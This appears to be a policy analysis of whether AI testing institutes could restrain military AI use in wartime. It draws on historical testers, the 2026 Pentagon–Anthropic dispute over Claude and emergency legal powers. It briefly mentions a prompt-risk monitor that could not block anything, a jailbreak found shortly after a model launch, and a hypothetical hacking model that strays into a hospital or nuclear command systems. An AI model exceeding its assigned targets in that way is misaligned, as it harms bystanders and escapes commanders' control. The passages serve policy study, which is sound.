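DOT&E judged two ambulance versions effective, suitable and survivable, but the March 2010 assessment found that some MRAPs needed improvements. DOT&E's *MRAP Family of Vehicles* lists that assessment as going to both Congress and the defense secretary. The Pentagon acted on problems like these, but slowly. By fiscal year 2012 it had bought 2,071 new chassis and blast kits for one type, the Caiman, which left crews too vulnerable and had trouble crossing some ground. In March 2013 DOT&E told Congress that a kit fitted under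 the all-terrain model was a "significant improvement" over the original, which soldiers had by then been using for more than three years.

The Pentagon was still probably right to hurry, because soldiers would have kept riding in Humvees while they waited for a perfect vehicle. The testers influenced which vehicles the Pentagon bought and how it improved them, but they had almost no influence over how quickly troops got them.

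The MRAP case applies only partly to AI. An MRAP's weaknesses were fairly easy to see after an explosion, and engineers could bolt on more armour. If an AI model misreads intelligence, its users may never find out, so testing after deployment could miss the fault. The alternative to a new model may also be a trained analyst, a better substitute than the Humvee was for the MRAP. DOT&E's strongest powers apply to major weapons programmes, and an AI model that the Pentagon rents as a service might not count as one.

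The institutes lack the legal protection that the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation has. Officials could pause the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation's reports with an instruction, but they would have to break or change a law to stop the Director's reports to Congress. A law doesn't guarantee enough staff to do the work, however, and the Pentagon cut the Director's office sharply in 2025.

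### The Atomic Energy Commission

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian body, in 1946 to take over the atomic bomb programme from the Army. The commission designed and built the country's nuclear weapons. In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to own reactors and asked the commission both to encourage the new industry and to license its plants as safe.

The two jobs conflicted because a strict safety rule could delay reactors that the commission had promised would produce cheap power. The best-known example is the dispute over emergency cooling. If a reactor loses its cooling water, a backup system is supposed to flood the core before it melts. In small-scale tests in Idaho around 1970, much of the emergency water failed to reach the model core. The commission issued interim rules that it considered safe enough, but some experts from its own laboratories expressed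 doubts at public hearings in 1972 and 1973. In 1971 a federal court also ruled that the commission was not weighing environmental harm properly when it licensed plants.

In October 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission. It gave licensing and safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and research and weapons to another new agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy. Congress did this partly because the old commission had both promoted and regulated nuclear power, which was a conflict of interest, and partly because the 1973 oil crisis made politicians want an agency that could concentrate on developing energy. The split therefore served people who wanted more nuclear power as well as those who wanted it to be safer.

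The commission shows that a conflict of interest can last twenty years when both jobs have powerful supporters. The American centre has a milder version of the same conflict, because it both tests American companies' models and defends those companies abroad. No war forced the change at the commission, so its history isn't evidence of how fast a regulator gives way in a crisis.

The new regulator was independent, but the split gave it no authority over nuclear weapons. The EU made a similar choice when it exempted military systems from the AI Act. Giving a civilian regulator more independence does little to restrain the armed forces if the law exempts them.

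### The pattern and an exception

The four cases suggest that a body's behaviour in wartime depends largely on whom it answers to and whether it has a stake in the product.

| Type of body | What happened | Closest AI body today |
|---|---|---|
| Technical laboratory in a civilian department | Became a weapons developer | The American centre and the British institute |
| Tester inside the service that buys the weapon | Defended its products | The Ministry of Defence's own checks; partly the NSA |
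| Tester with a statute and a line to Congress | Kept some influence, mostly after delivery | None |
| Promoter and regulator in one agency | Safety competed with promotion until Congress split the agency | The American centre, in a milder form |

These four cases are a small sample from one country. The German navy's experience offers a partial check on the second row. Its torpedoes had almost the same faults as the Mark 14, and the navy's own testers also defended them, but Grand Admiral Erich Raeder punished the testers, having four senior officers court-martialled. He acted only after the torpedoes had failed in battle, however, so the German testers were no more useful than the American ones in keeping a faulty weapon out of combat.

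The National Bureau of Standards is a better counterexample because it only partly fits its row in the table. During the Second World War it helped the military while still holding back products that failed its tests. Some of its staff built weapons, while others continued to test gauge blocks, the precisely cut pieces of metal that factories used as master standards for measuring parts. Wartime demand for the blocks rose suddenly, and inexperienced firms made them in a hurry. The Bureau rejected large numbers of defective sets until the makers met its standards. It was similarly strict with quartz crystals for military radios, and in 1942 it found only about a quarter of the raw crystal good enough.

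Two things probably made this possible. The Bureau had not designed the gauge blocks, so its reputation did not depend on them. Strict testing also served the war effort. One faulty gauge could spoil parts in a whole factory, so the people who wanted the blocks also wanted the bad ones rejected.

The number of suppliers mattered too. When the Bureau rejected a set of gauge blocks, or the Pentagon disliked one company's MRAP, other suppliers were available. But Newport had a monopoly on torpedoes, so a submarine captain who distrusted the Mark 14 usually had to fire it anyway. Several companies now make frontier models, so a tester who finds one unreliable can recommend another. That advantage would shrink if the armed forces built their planning or targeting systems around a single model, because rejecting it during a war would then mean doing without those systems.

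## Who tested military AI during the 2026 war with Iran

When the United States went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, it had a targeting system that reportedly contained one company's frontier model, Anthropic's Claude. The day before, Trump had ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon and the cloud companies that host Claude had tested it before the armed forces used it. The main public dispute over limits on Claude's use was between the Pentagon and Anthropic, first in contract talks and then in court.

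### What the armed forces did with frontier models

The best-documented system is the Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir that combines satellite images, surveillance and other intelligence. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior American officials, the Pentagon used it to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, confirmed that his forces used "advanced AI tools". According to RTÉ, he said that the tools cut some work from hours or days to seconds, and that humans would always decide what to shoot.

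Maven is not a frontier model, and the evidence that Claude worked inside it is weaker. The Washington Post reported that Claude was embedded in Maven, in a story reprinted by The News and based partly on unnamed people familiar with the system. According to *Trump’s strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars* (Angelo, 2026), The Wall Street Journal reported that the military used Claude in its attack on Iran despite Trump's order.

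Court papers support part of this, although the two passages quoted here don't mention Iran. A federal appeals court wrote in April that the Pentagon had used Claude since 2024 "in connection with various military operations", as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In a memo of 2 March, the Pentagon also complained that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of their technology in "our warfighting systems".

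| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| AI tools sifted data during the war, and people made the final decisions | Official, from Admiral Cooper |
| Maven helped pick targets and weapons | Senior officials |
| American forces struck 1,000 targets on the first day and over 13,000 by 9 April | Official, from Central Command |
| Claude was part of Maven and helped with the strikes | Press reports from unnamed sources |
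| What exactly Claude did, and how often it was wrong | Unclear |

The target counts come from Vision of Humanity. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. The increase isn't due to software alone, since the number of strikes also depends on aircraft, missiles and target lists that staff prepared before the war. At that pace, officers have little time to check each recommendation. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* warns that as such tools become normal, armed forces may give up human consideration to gain speed.

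On the first day of the war, a bomb hit a primary school in Minab and killed over 170 people, most of them students. The New York Times, citing American officials, reported that an investigation had found the United States responsible. That finding does not establish whether AI helped select the target. If AI did, testing the model alone might not have prevented the strike, because a model that reasons well can still select the wrong target if its map is out of date.

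### Who tests American military AI

The fullest public account of how the Pentagon tests Claude is in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Judge Rita Lin wrote it in the lawsuit over Anthropic's ban. Before approving a new Claude model for deployment, the Pentagon and outside cloud providers run security tests and their own evaluations. They give the model prompts that imitate real tasks, then compare its behaviour with baselines and with human responses. Anthropic does not perform or supervise the tests and only responds to the Pentagon's feedback and requests.

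This account rests on Anthropic's evidence, but the Pentagon did not rebut it. So the armed forces did not use a commercial chatbot untested. However, Lin's description gives no pass mark or results, and it covers only Claude, not Maven as a whole. A model that summarises reports accurately in a test may still mislead an officer who has seconds to read the summary.

Several offices and one directive govern this kind of testing:

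| Office or rule | Main job | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office | Writes methods for testing AI and helps the forces adopt it | Promotes the technology it assesses |
| Director of Operational Test and Evaluation | Reports independently on weapons tests | Lost about half its staff in 2025 |
| NSA's AI Security Center | Protects AI in national security systems from theft and attack | Concerned with security more than accuracy |
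| Directive 3000.09 | Requires senior review and realistic tests of autonomous weapons | Leaves out software that only advises a person |

In July 2025 the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, the Pentagon's central AI office, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to bring AI into the department's work. The following month the Pentagon put the office under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who later negotiated with Anthropic and wrote the memo against the company. Because the office is responsible for bringing AI into the department, it has good reason to find faults that would embarrass it later but little reason to recommend waiting.

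The operational test office is more independent. Congress created it because lawmakers did not trust the armed services to evaluate their own weapons. In May 2025, nine months before the war, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff from 94 people to 46 (30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader) and ended its contractor support. Hegseth said that a review had found duplicated work and that the cut would save more than $300 million a year. The office's legal duties did not change.

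The NSA set up its AI Security Center in 2023 to help protect American AI from hackers and foreign spies. This matters in a war because an enemy could try to hijack the military's models. But even a fully secure model can make errors, such as misidentifying a school as a barracks.

Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023, is the Pentagon's strictest rule on autonomy. It covers weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Senior civilian and military officials must approve most new weapons of this kind before development and again before use, though the deputy defense secretary can waive this review when the military need is urgent. All such weapons must let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

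Officials say Maven recommends targets to people, who then decide. By that description, it falls outside the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon, even though it probably influenced far more strikes than any such weapon. The legal distinction depends on whether a person decides, not on how carefully that person can check the machine's advice.

### How the rules changed in 2026

Hegseth issued a new AI strategy on 9 January, seven weeks before the war. Its subsection "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism" requires every Pentagon contract for AI services to allow "any lawful use". The strategy calls for getting the newest models to users within 30 days of their public release, and sets up a board that can waive requirements not written into law. That schedule leaves little time for a long trial with the people who will use the model.

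Trump's Memorandum 11 ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 and standard tests for national security AI, but it came in June, months after the first strikes. So in the opening weeks US forces worked under the 2023 version of the directive and a strategy that treated testing partly as an obstacle.

### The two limits in Anthropic's contract

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used a version called Claude Gov. Anthropic's terms for it were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

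These limits were only promises in a contract. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts and had no technical way to enforce its terms. Claude Gov included a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the monitor could not block anything.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them, but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous killing. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Michael that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, the company argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

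On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, which would treat it as a danger to national security and exclude it from military work. Alternatively, he might treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without limits.

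Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He said that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. On the afternoon of 27 February, the day before the war began, Trump ordered all agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth then barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company.

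Michael gave the Pentagon's reasons in a memo of 2 March, arguing that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", and that the Pentagon would be running a "black box controlled by a hostile party". He later said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for permission to go past one of the limits. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports a related argument that the company might "pull the plug" because of its ideological views.

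The strongest part of this case is that a commander under missile attack can't wait for a company's approval, and that voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's board. Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that a supplier's control over lawful uses of a critical system makes operations uncertain.

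The fear of a remote shutdown has less support. The Pentagon did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company can't access, alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. A deployed model also doesn't change by itself, though Michael's memo suggested it might. Anthropic can still refuse to supply the next model, which would matter more in a long war.

"All lawful uses" also leaves open the question Amodei had raised, because a lawful use can still be a bad idea if the model isn't good enough. Anthropic had an obvious interest in defending its own judgement on this, and the Pentagon in ignoring it. Government testers could have given both sides firmer evidence by measuring how often Claude confused civilians with soldiers under realistic conditions.

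### Two courts reach opposite results

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. The company therefore had to bring two cases, one before Lin in California and one before the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk |
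| 26 March | Lin suspends the bans and the designation before her |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit refuses to suspend the other designation |
| 27 August | Lin rules for Anthropic on most of its claims |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit upholds the other designation, 2–1 |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case |

Lin's March order did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or stop it from changing suppliers. In August Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a proper chance to respond first. The law she applied defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she found that Anthropic did not fit that definition. By then the Pentagon had backed away from its claim that the company had a backdoor into deployed models. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier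 than any other "black box" AI model.

Its behaviour had also weakened its case. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal letter, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

The D.C. Circuit gave the Pentagon much more latitude. In April it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the supply of AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, two of the three judges suggested that an unpredictable model and a distrusted supplier could be enough to justify the supply-risk label. One of them, Gregory Katsas, said Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic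 Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

Katsas wrote the September opinion. The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a national security risk in Claude's continued use (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

Unpredictability alone is a strange reason to exclude only Anthropic, because every frontier model the armed forces might buy instead is also unpredictable. It is a better reason to test them all. Lin noted that the Pentagon's official record did not cover its own tests of Claude before deployment, or why they would fail to detect drift or hidden biases. Those tests should have eased some of Michael's fears unless they were poor, in which case the forces had been relying on poor tests for two years.

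### Mythos and the move away from Claude

While the Pentagon was defending the ban, other officials wanted Anthropic's newest model. The NSA was starting to use Mythos, according to news reports in April, and White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on it. In June parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5, according to DiMolfetta (2026), *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*. The New York Times reported that the agency had been using it to find weaknesses in software, according to *US spy agency loses access to key AI tool*, an article from the Russian state outlet RT that Iran Herald reposted.

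According to the Times, the loss came after the Commerce Department's export-control order, which was a separate dispute from the one over military use. Commerce soon lifted those controls, but the Pentagon's designation stayed in place. After Lin's August ruling, Michael announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. His statement was consistent with the ruling insofar as the second designation, then still before the D.C. Circuit, remained in force.

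The Pentagon was meanwhile replacing Claude. In early March it gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. By 10 September, its technology chief said, about 90% of its classified AI work had moved to other systems (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). It expected to move the rest by October and was starting to use frontier models tuned for military work (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Replacing one model was therefore expected to take about seven months, even though the president had ordered it and rival companies were ready to help. OpenAI had announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of Trump's ban.

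The legal dispute was still open in late November. Anthropic argued in its petition that the D.C. Circuit had given the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thought the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Observers also expected the government to appeal Lin's decision (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

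### How much the contract and the courts restrained

The disputed limits came from a supplier's contract. They were narrow and probably did not cover the reported use of Claude in Iran, where people made the final decisions on targets. Anthropic did not object to that kind of work. Before the ban, Amodei had also confirmed to the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to an earlier use of its tools that a company executive had reportedly questioned.

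Lin limited how far the government could punish a company for insisting on its terms, which makes it safer for future suppliers to do the same. Neither Lin nor the D.C. Circuit decided what the armed forces may do with AI. The D.C. Circuit's April order suggests that judges will be most reluctant to interfere during a war.

A contract can restrict a government's use of a company's product only while the government wants the product more than it dislikes the conditions. The Pentagon could escape Anthropic's limits by switching to another supplier. By October the two limits were due to disappear from classified work along with Claude.

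### Where the American centre and the British institute could have come in

Neither the American centre nor the British institute had the authority to approve or stop a wartime use of AI, so anything they contributed would have been advice. According to Lin, the cloud providers and the Pentagon itself test Claude before the Pentagon approves it.

Such advice could have reached the armed forces in several ways. The American centre chairs the TRAINS Taskforce, whose members include the Pentagon's AI office and the NSA, so one member could have warned the others about Claude. The American and British bodies had both tested earlier Claude models before release, and Anthropic may have fixed problems they found before any soldier used Claude. British testers could also have shared concerns with their American counterparts, or with the Ministry of Defence through its science laboratory.

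Public documents are a poor guide to whether any of this happened. A finding about a model inside a targeting system would reveal what the system does and how an enemy might fool it, so officials would almost certainly classify the finding. If a tester's warning had led a commander to use Claude for summaries but not for ranking targets, the people who knew would have been forbidden to say so. Secrecy would also hide any help the centre gave the Pentagon in getting better results from Claude.

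### How far the case carries over to a war with China

In a larger war, the Pentagon would probably still test its own AI. Software that only advises a person would still fall outside the definition of an autonomous weapon unless officials changed the definition. Judges who deferred to the Pentagon during the war with Iran would have more reason to do so.

The government's treatment of Anthropic is a worse guide to what it would do in a war with China. Trump could ban a leading supplier on the eve of the war with Iran because Iran does not build frontier models and several American companies do. China builds its own, and some are only months behind the American ones. Officers who believe that the enemy is using AI to plan faster would find it harder to justify waiting for a test, and a president would find it harder to give up one of the best models over a contract dispute.

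The war could also threaten the supply of advanced AI chips. Factories in Taiwan make most of them, and a blockade or invasion could stop deliveries for months or years. The Pentagon and commercial customers would then compete for existing computers. Moving classified work to another supplier took seven months with new chips still arriving, and it could take longer without them. Compelling a company to provide its model, Hegseth's other threat, would then become more attractive than blacklisting it.

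A capable enemy also makes skipping tests more dangerous. Chinese hackers would try to steal American models, feed them false information and exploit the weaknesses of any that American forces used widely. A mistaken strike on a nuclear-armed country could start a much worse war. These are strong reasons for more testing, but a war with China would also put the Pentagon under much more pressure to act quickly than the war with Iran did.

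## What the institutes would probably do in a war over Taiwan

China claims Taiwan as its territory and has never ruled out taking it by force. A war could start with a Chinese invasion or blockade. No treaty obliges the United States or Britain to fight for Taiwan, and neither government has published a plan for what its AI institute would do in such a war. Any forecast is therefore an inference from what the law allows, what the institutes can do and how both governments have behaved so far.

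### Emergency powers over AI models

The main American law for directing companies in wartime is the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War. Under Title I, the president can move a military order to the front of a company's queue, and officials do this regularly, including for software. The president can also make a company accept an order, and can allocate goods and services "upon such conditions" as the president thinks necessary. Presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, so its limits are largely untested (Rozenshtein 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*).

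How far Title I reaches depends on what the Pentagon asks for. If it wants the model other customers get, but sooner, the law clearly supports it. If it wants a model without the developer's contractual limits, as Hegseth did in February, both sides have a case. The government can argue that the weights are the same and only the terms differ. The developer can answer that it has never sold that service to anyone, and the regulations normally let a company refuse an order for something it does not supply. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power gives the government a somewhat stronger case. An order to retrain a model so that it stops refusing would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks like a new product and the developer could claim that its training choices are protected speech.

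Neither demand has a precedent. Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* quotes an expert, Dodge, as saying the government had never used the act to make a company produce something the company considered unsafe. A developer that ignored an order would risk criminal penalties, so it would probably comply under protest and ask a judge to block the order temporarily. Judges can do so within days, though the D.C. Circuit's April order suggests they would hesitate during a war.

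For testers, the most useful part of the act is Title VII, which lets the government collect information. Biden used it in Executive Order 14110 to make developers report on their training, red-team results and model weights. A president could use it again to get a developer's own test results quickly. It is less clear that a power to collect information would cover hands-on testing.

The act is due to expire on 11 December 2026. Congress moved the date from 30 September in a stopgap spending bill that became law in early September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) contains the text of the extension. Congress would surely renew the act in a war, though perhaps not at once. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, records a lapse from October 1990 to August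 1991, a period that included all the fighting in the Gulf War. President George H. W. Bush had to use other laws to give military orders priority.

A House committee has voted 41–0 to renew the Defense Production Act for five years and to limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). That limit would hardly matter in a war over Taiwan, since a president could declare an emergency in the first hours of a blockade.

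Export controls can stop other people from using a model, though they cannot deliver it to the armed forces. Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic was an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells a company that it needs a licence. The department had used such letters fairly often to restrict chip exports to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented. The letter rested partly on the risk that the models would reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A customer with employees in Canada has challenged the order in court, but the government would find that risk much easier to prove during a war with China.

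Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat can block dealings in which foreigners have an interest. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, 2024) ranked the act among the more promising laws for overseeing AI. A later article in Lawfare, a legal publication, dismissed it as a basis for making developers submit models for vetting. Both may be right, because a president would be using the law in the ordinary way to cut off a Chinese customer, but not to make an American company let testers in.

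Britain's closest equivalent is Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. It lets ministers make emergency regulations, including ones that requisition property, when a war threatens serious damage to the country's security. The regulations last up to 30 days, and lapse sooner if Parliament does not approve them within a week. Parliament can also pass new laws very quickly, as it did on 22 May 1940, when it took one day to give the government control over all persons and property. But these powers work well only on people and computers in Britain. Ministers could do little to OpenAI or Anthropic. They could give orders to Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, though its American parent may keep the model weights elsewhere.

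| Law | Compel access for testing | Order delivery to the military | Stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, Title I | Possibly, as a priority order | Yes for products on sale; disputed for altered ones | Possibly, by allocation; untested |
| Defense Production Act, Title VII | Reports and test results | No | No |
| US export controls | No, but useful as pressure | No | Yes, for foreigners |
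| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Probably not | No | Possibly, for foreigners |
| Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | Possibly, within Britain | Possibly, within Britain | Possibly, within Britain |
| Britain's Export Control Act 2002 | No | No | Transfers abroad only |

American law therefore makes it easier to get a model to the armed forces than to require anyone to test it first. All these powers belong to presidents, ministers and department heads, and neither institute can use them.

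### How each function would change

These predictions are inferences. They apply to both institutes unless the table separates them, and they assume that their own country is fighting.

| Function | Prediction | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber testing | Grow; customer shifts to the NSA, GCHQ and the forces | The same tests serve attackers and defenders |
| Chemical and biological uplift tests | Shrink | Human studies take weeks, and managers would move staff to cyber work |
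| Assessment of Chinese models | Grow; customer shifts to intelligence agencies | Commanders want to know what the enemy's AI can do |
| Security of AI agents | Grow; forces and essential services become the main customers | Chinese hackers would try to hijack agents |
| Loss-of-control research | American centre: shrink, or continue as reliability work. British institute: continue, more slowly | Most of it pays off after the war |
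| Publication | Nearly stop for American models | Reports would show an enemy where to attack |
| Sharing with allies | Shrink to a few governments | Most of the material would be classified |

The growth in work on Chinese models might not last. The American centre tested GLM-5.2 using weights that a Chinese company had published. Beijing would have good reason to stop such releases in a war, and its military models were never public. After a few months the centre might have little new to download, and spies would be the main source of information about Chinese AI.

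The forecast for biological testing is the least certain. If intelligence agencies feared a biological attack, or if a criminal group tried one while the police were busy, this work could grow faster than anything except cyber testing. Otherwise, testers would probably keep the automated biology questions, which take days, and drop the studies with human volunteers.

The two bodies would still publish some of their work. They would want to warn companies about Chinese models, as they did with Kimi K3, and such warnings would also be useful propaganda. The American centre already had orders to pause its reports on models in June 2026, when there was no blockade.

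### The case that the institutes would speed up deployment

The best argument that this outcome is likely comes from the people who worry most about it. RUSI observes that bodies built to examine AI have moved from "safety" towards "security", and that even private evaluators increasingly work with national security agencies. Khlaaf feared in 2025 that the British institute would quickly approve military AI. A war over Taiwan would strengthen the trends they describe, though neither was writing about Taiwan.

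The institutes' testing skills would transfer almost directly to military cyber units, since both try to get a model's best performance at hacking. The American centre's agreements with developers already allow classified testing, and both institutes have partners in defence and intelligence. Without a new law or office, a government could informally request half a dozen staff who know how to get a model to finish a 32-step network attack.

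The staff would probably want to help, too. Many joined because they think powerful AI is dangerous in the wrong hands, and in a war with China they would see China's as the wrong hands.

The best objection is that the institutes might be willing to help but make very little difference, because the armed forces may not need them the way they needed the National Bureau of Standards in 1940. The NSA has far more hackers than the American centre has staff, and the developers' engineers, who know each model better than any outsider, could work directly with the Pentagon.

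### The case that they would hold it back

None of the sources predicts that an institute will restrain its own country's armed forces in a war. Khlaaf, and Cole and Wilkinson in Britain, argue that independent testing ought to restrain them. The strongest reason to think testing could do so is that the Trump administration told the US armed forces to adopt only reliable and controllable systems.

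Commanders also have a selfish interest in keeping AI models under control. A model that an American unit uses to break into Chinese military networks could stray and shut down a hospital in a neutral country. It could also enter the systems that control China's nuclear weapons, which officers in Beijing might take for the start of a first strike. The British institute's July incident with Mythos 5 makes this a realistic worry. An officer who read the institute's findings would have a good reason to require a person's approval for every new target.

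Testers tend to find faults, as they did in Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models. Even without the power to veto a model, a tester could privately warn that it is fine for summaries but poor at ranking targets, and that could narrow its use within a day. A similar warning would have helped submariners in 1942, whose torpedoes were faulty.

A commander compares the model with the alternative. If the Navy is losing ships, a system that fails one time in twenty may look much better than a slower method that loses the battle, and the commander may be right. Faults that would stop a deployment in peacetime would only be noted in the instructions. Warnings about them would also be secret, so nobody outside could ask why officers had ignored them. The American centre would have good access to models, but little of the other three things a testing body needs to slow or stop a deployment.

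### The case that decisions would go around them

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) notes that the NSA both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thought Lutnick's legal authority for the June order was plausible, though the facts behind it were murky. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Rozenshtein's wider argument that the government has enormous power over frontier AI and no coherent legal framework for using it. The forecast of a bypass in a war over Taiwan follows easily from these points, although none of these sources makes it.

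No rule requires either institute to approve a model before it goes to the armed forces, which already check their own AI. Hegseth's board can waive requirements that are not in law, and the American centre's advice is not even a requirement. The war with Iran showed that a formal warning may have little effect. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* notes that the Pentagon kept using Claude across its classified systems after calling Anthropic a threat to national security. Having disregarded its own warning, the Pentagon could certainly disregard one from a standards agency.

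The objection is that an institute can affect the result without taking part in the decision. Both institutes test models before release, so developers can fix faults before soldiers encounter them. After Hegseth's staff cuts, military testers may well ask for help with AI, which few of them understand. The White House officials who now help run the American centre can also call on it at any time.

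So the forecasts are compatible. The American centre could help the NSA get more out of a model, have no say in whether the forces use it, and still persuade the developer to fix a flaw. In the first months of a war, this combination seems more likely than any one of the three alone.

### One model on the first day of a blockade

Suppose an American developer finishes a model with strong hacking ability on the day a blockade begins, and the government uses the full 30 days that Trump's June order allows.

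The process starts when the developer asks whether its model is covered, so on the first day only the developer can cause a delay. After what happened to Anthropic in June, it would almost certainly ask. The Director of the NSA then decides, and could also cause a delay by deciding slowly. If the model is covered, the government's 30 days of access begin.

The White House order calls for that access to be subject to confidentiality, "use, and nondisclosure requirements", so handing a model over for assessment does not obviously let a military unit use it to attack China. The unit would need the developer's consent, a contract or an order under Title I. While lawyers worked on this, the NSA would run its classified tests, and the American centre could run its own under its agreement with the developer. The centre could warn everyone involved but could not halt the process.

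After 30 days the developer and the government agree on the trusted partners, and either can delay this by disputing the list. In a blockade, the first partners would probably be power companies, ports, phone networks and defence contractors. Lutnick could postpone the public release, at least for foreigners, with another export-control letter, and the White House could ask for more time, as it did with GPT-5.6.

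The White House could demand an answer in seven days without amending the order, which allows "up to" 30 days. The developer and the Director of the NSA could still cause delays, but each would have to explain to the president why the Navy is waiting. The defense secretary could also withhold the model from the forces, while the centre could only ask for more time.

Without a review, a contract or a Title I order could give the military the model the same day. The developer might gain a few days by suing. Otherwise, only the president, the defense secretary or a commander who distrusted the model could delay its use. Officials would have only the developer's own test results.

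| Test | 30 days | 7 days | No review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated hacking tests | Fit, with checks | Fit, with few checks | After delivery |
| Attacks on simulated networks | Fit | A limited number of runs | After delivery |
| Expert red teaming | Fits | A few days at most | After delivery |
| Trials of whether the model attacks the wrong targets | Partly fit | Do not fit | After delivery, if at all |
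| Human uplift study | Fits only if it starts at once | Does not fit | Does not fit |

These estimates are based on the times the British institute gave in 2024, and better tools may have shortened some of them. Without the checks that a seven-day review omits, a fault in the set-up can make a dangerous model look harmless.

More testing time does not guarantee a sound answer either. Anthropic's staff worked with the American government, the British institute and private testers before Fable 5's launch, and together they spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards. Amazon's researchers still found a jailbreak within days of the release.

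In a real blockade, the government would probably want to give its own forces the model at once but keep it from the public for longer than usual, because any customer might be working for China. So testing before public release could become longer and stricter while testing before military use nearly disappeared. Tests that finished too late for the military might still be done in time to protect the public.

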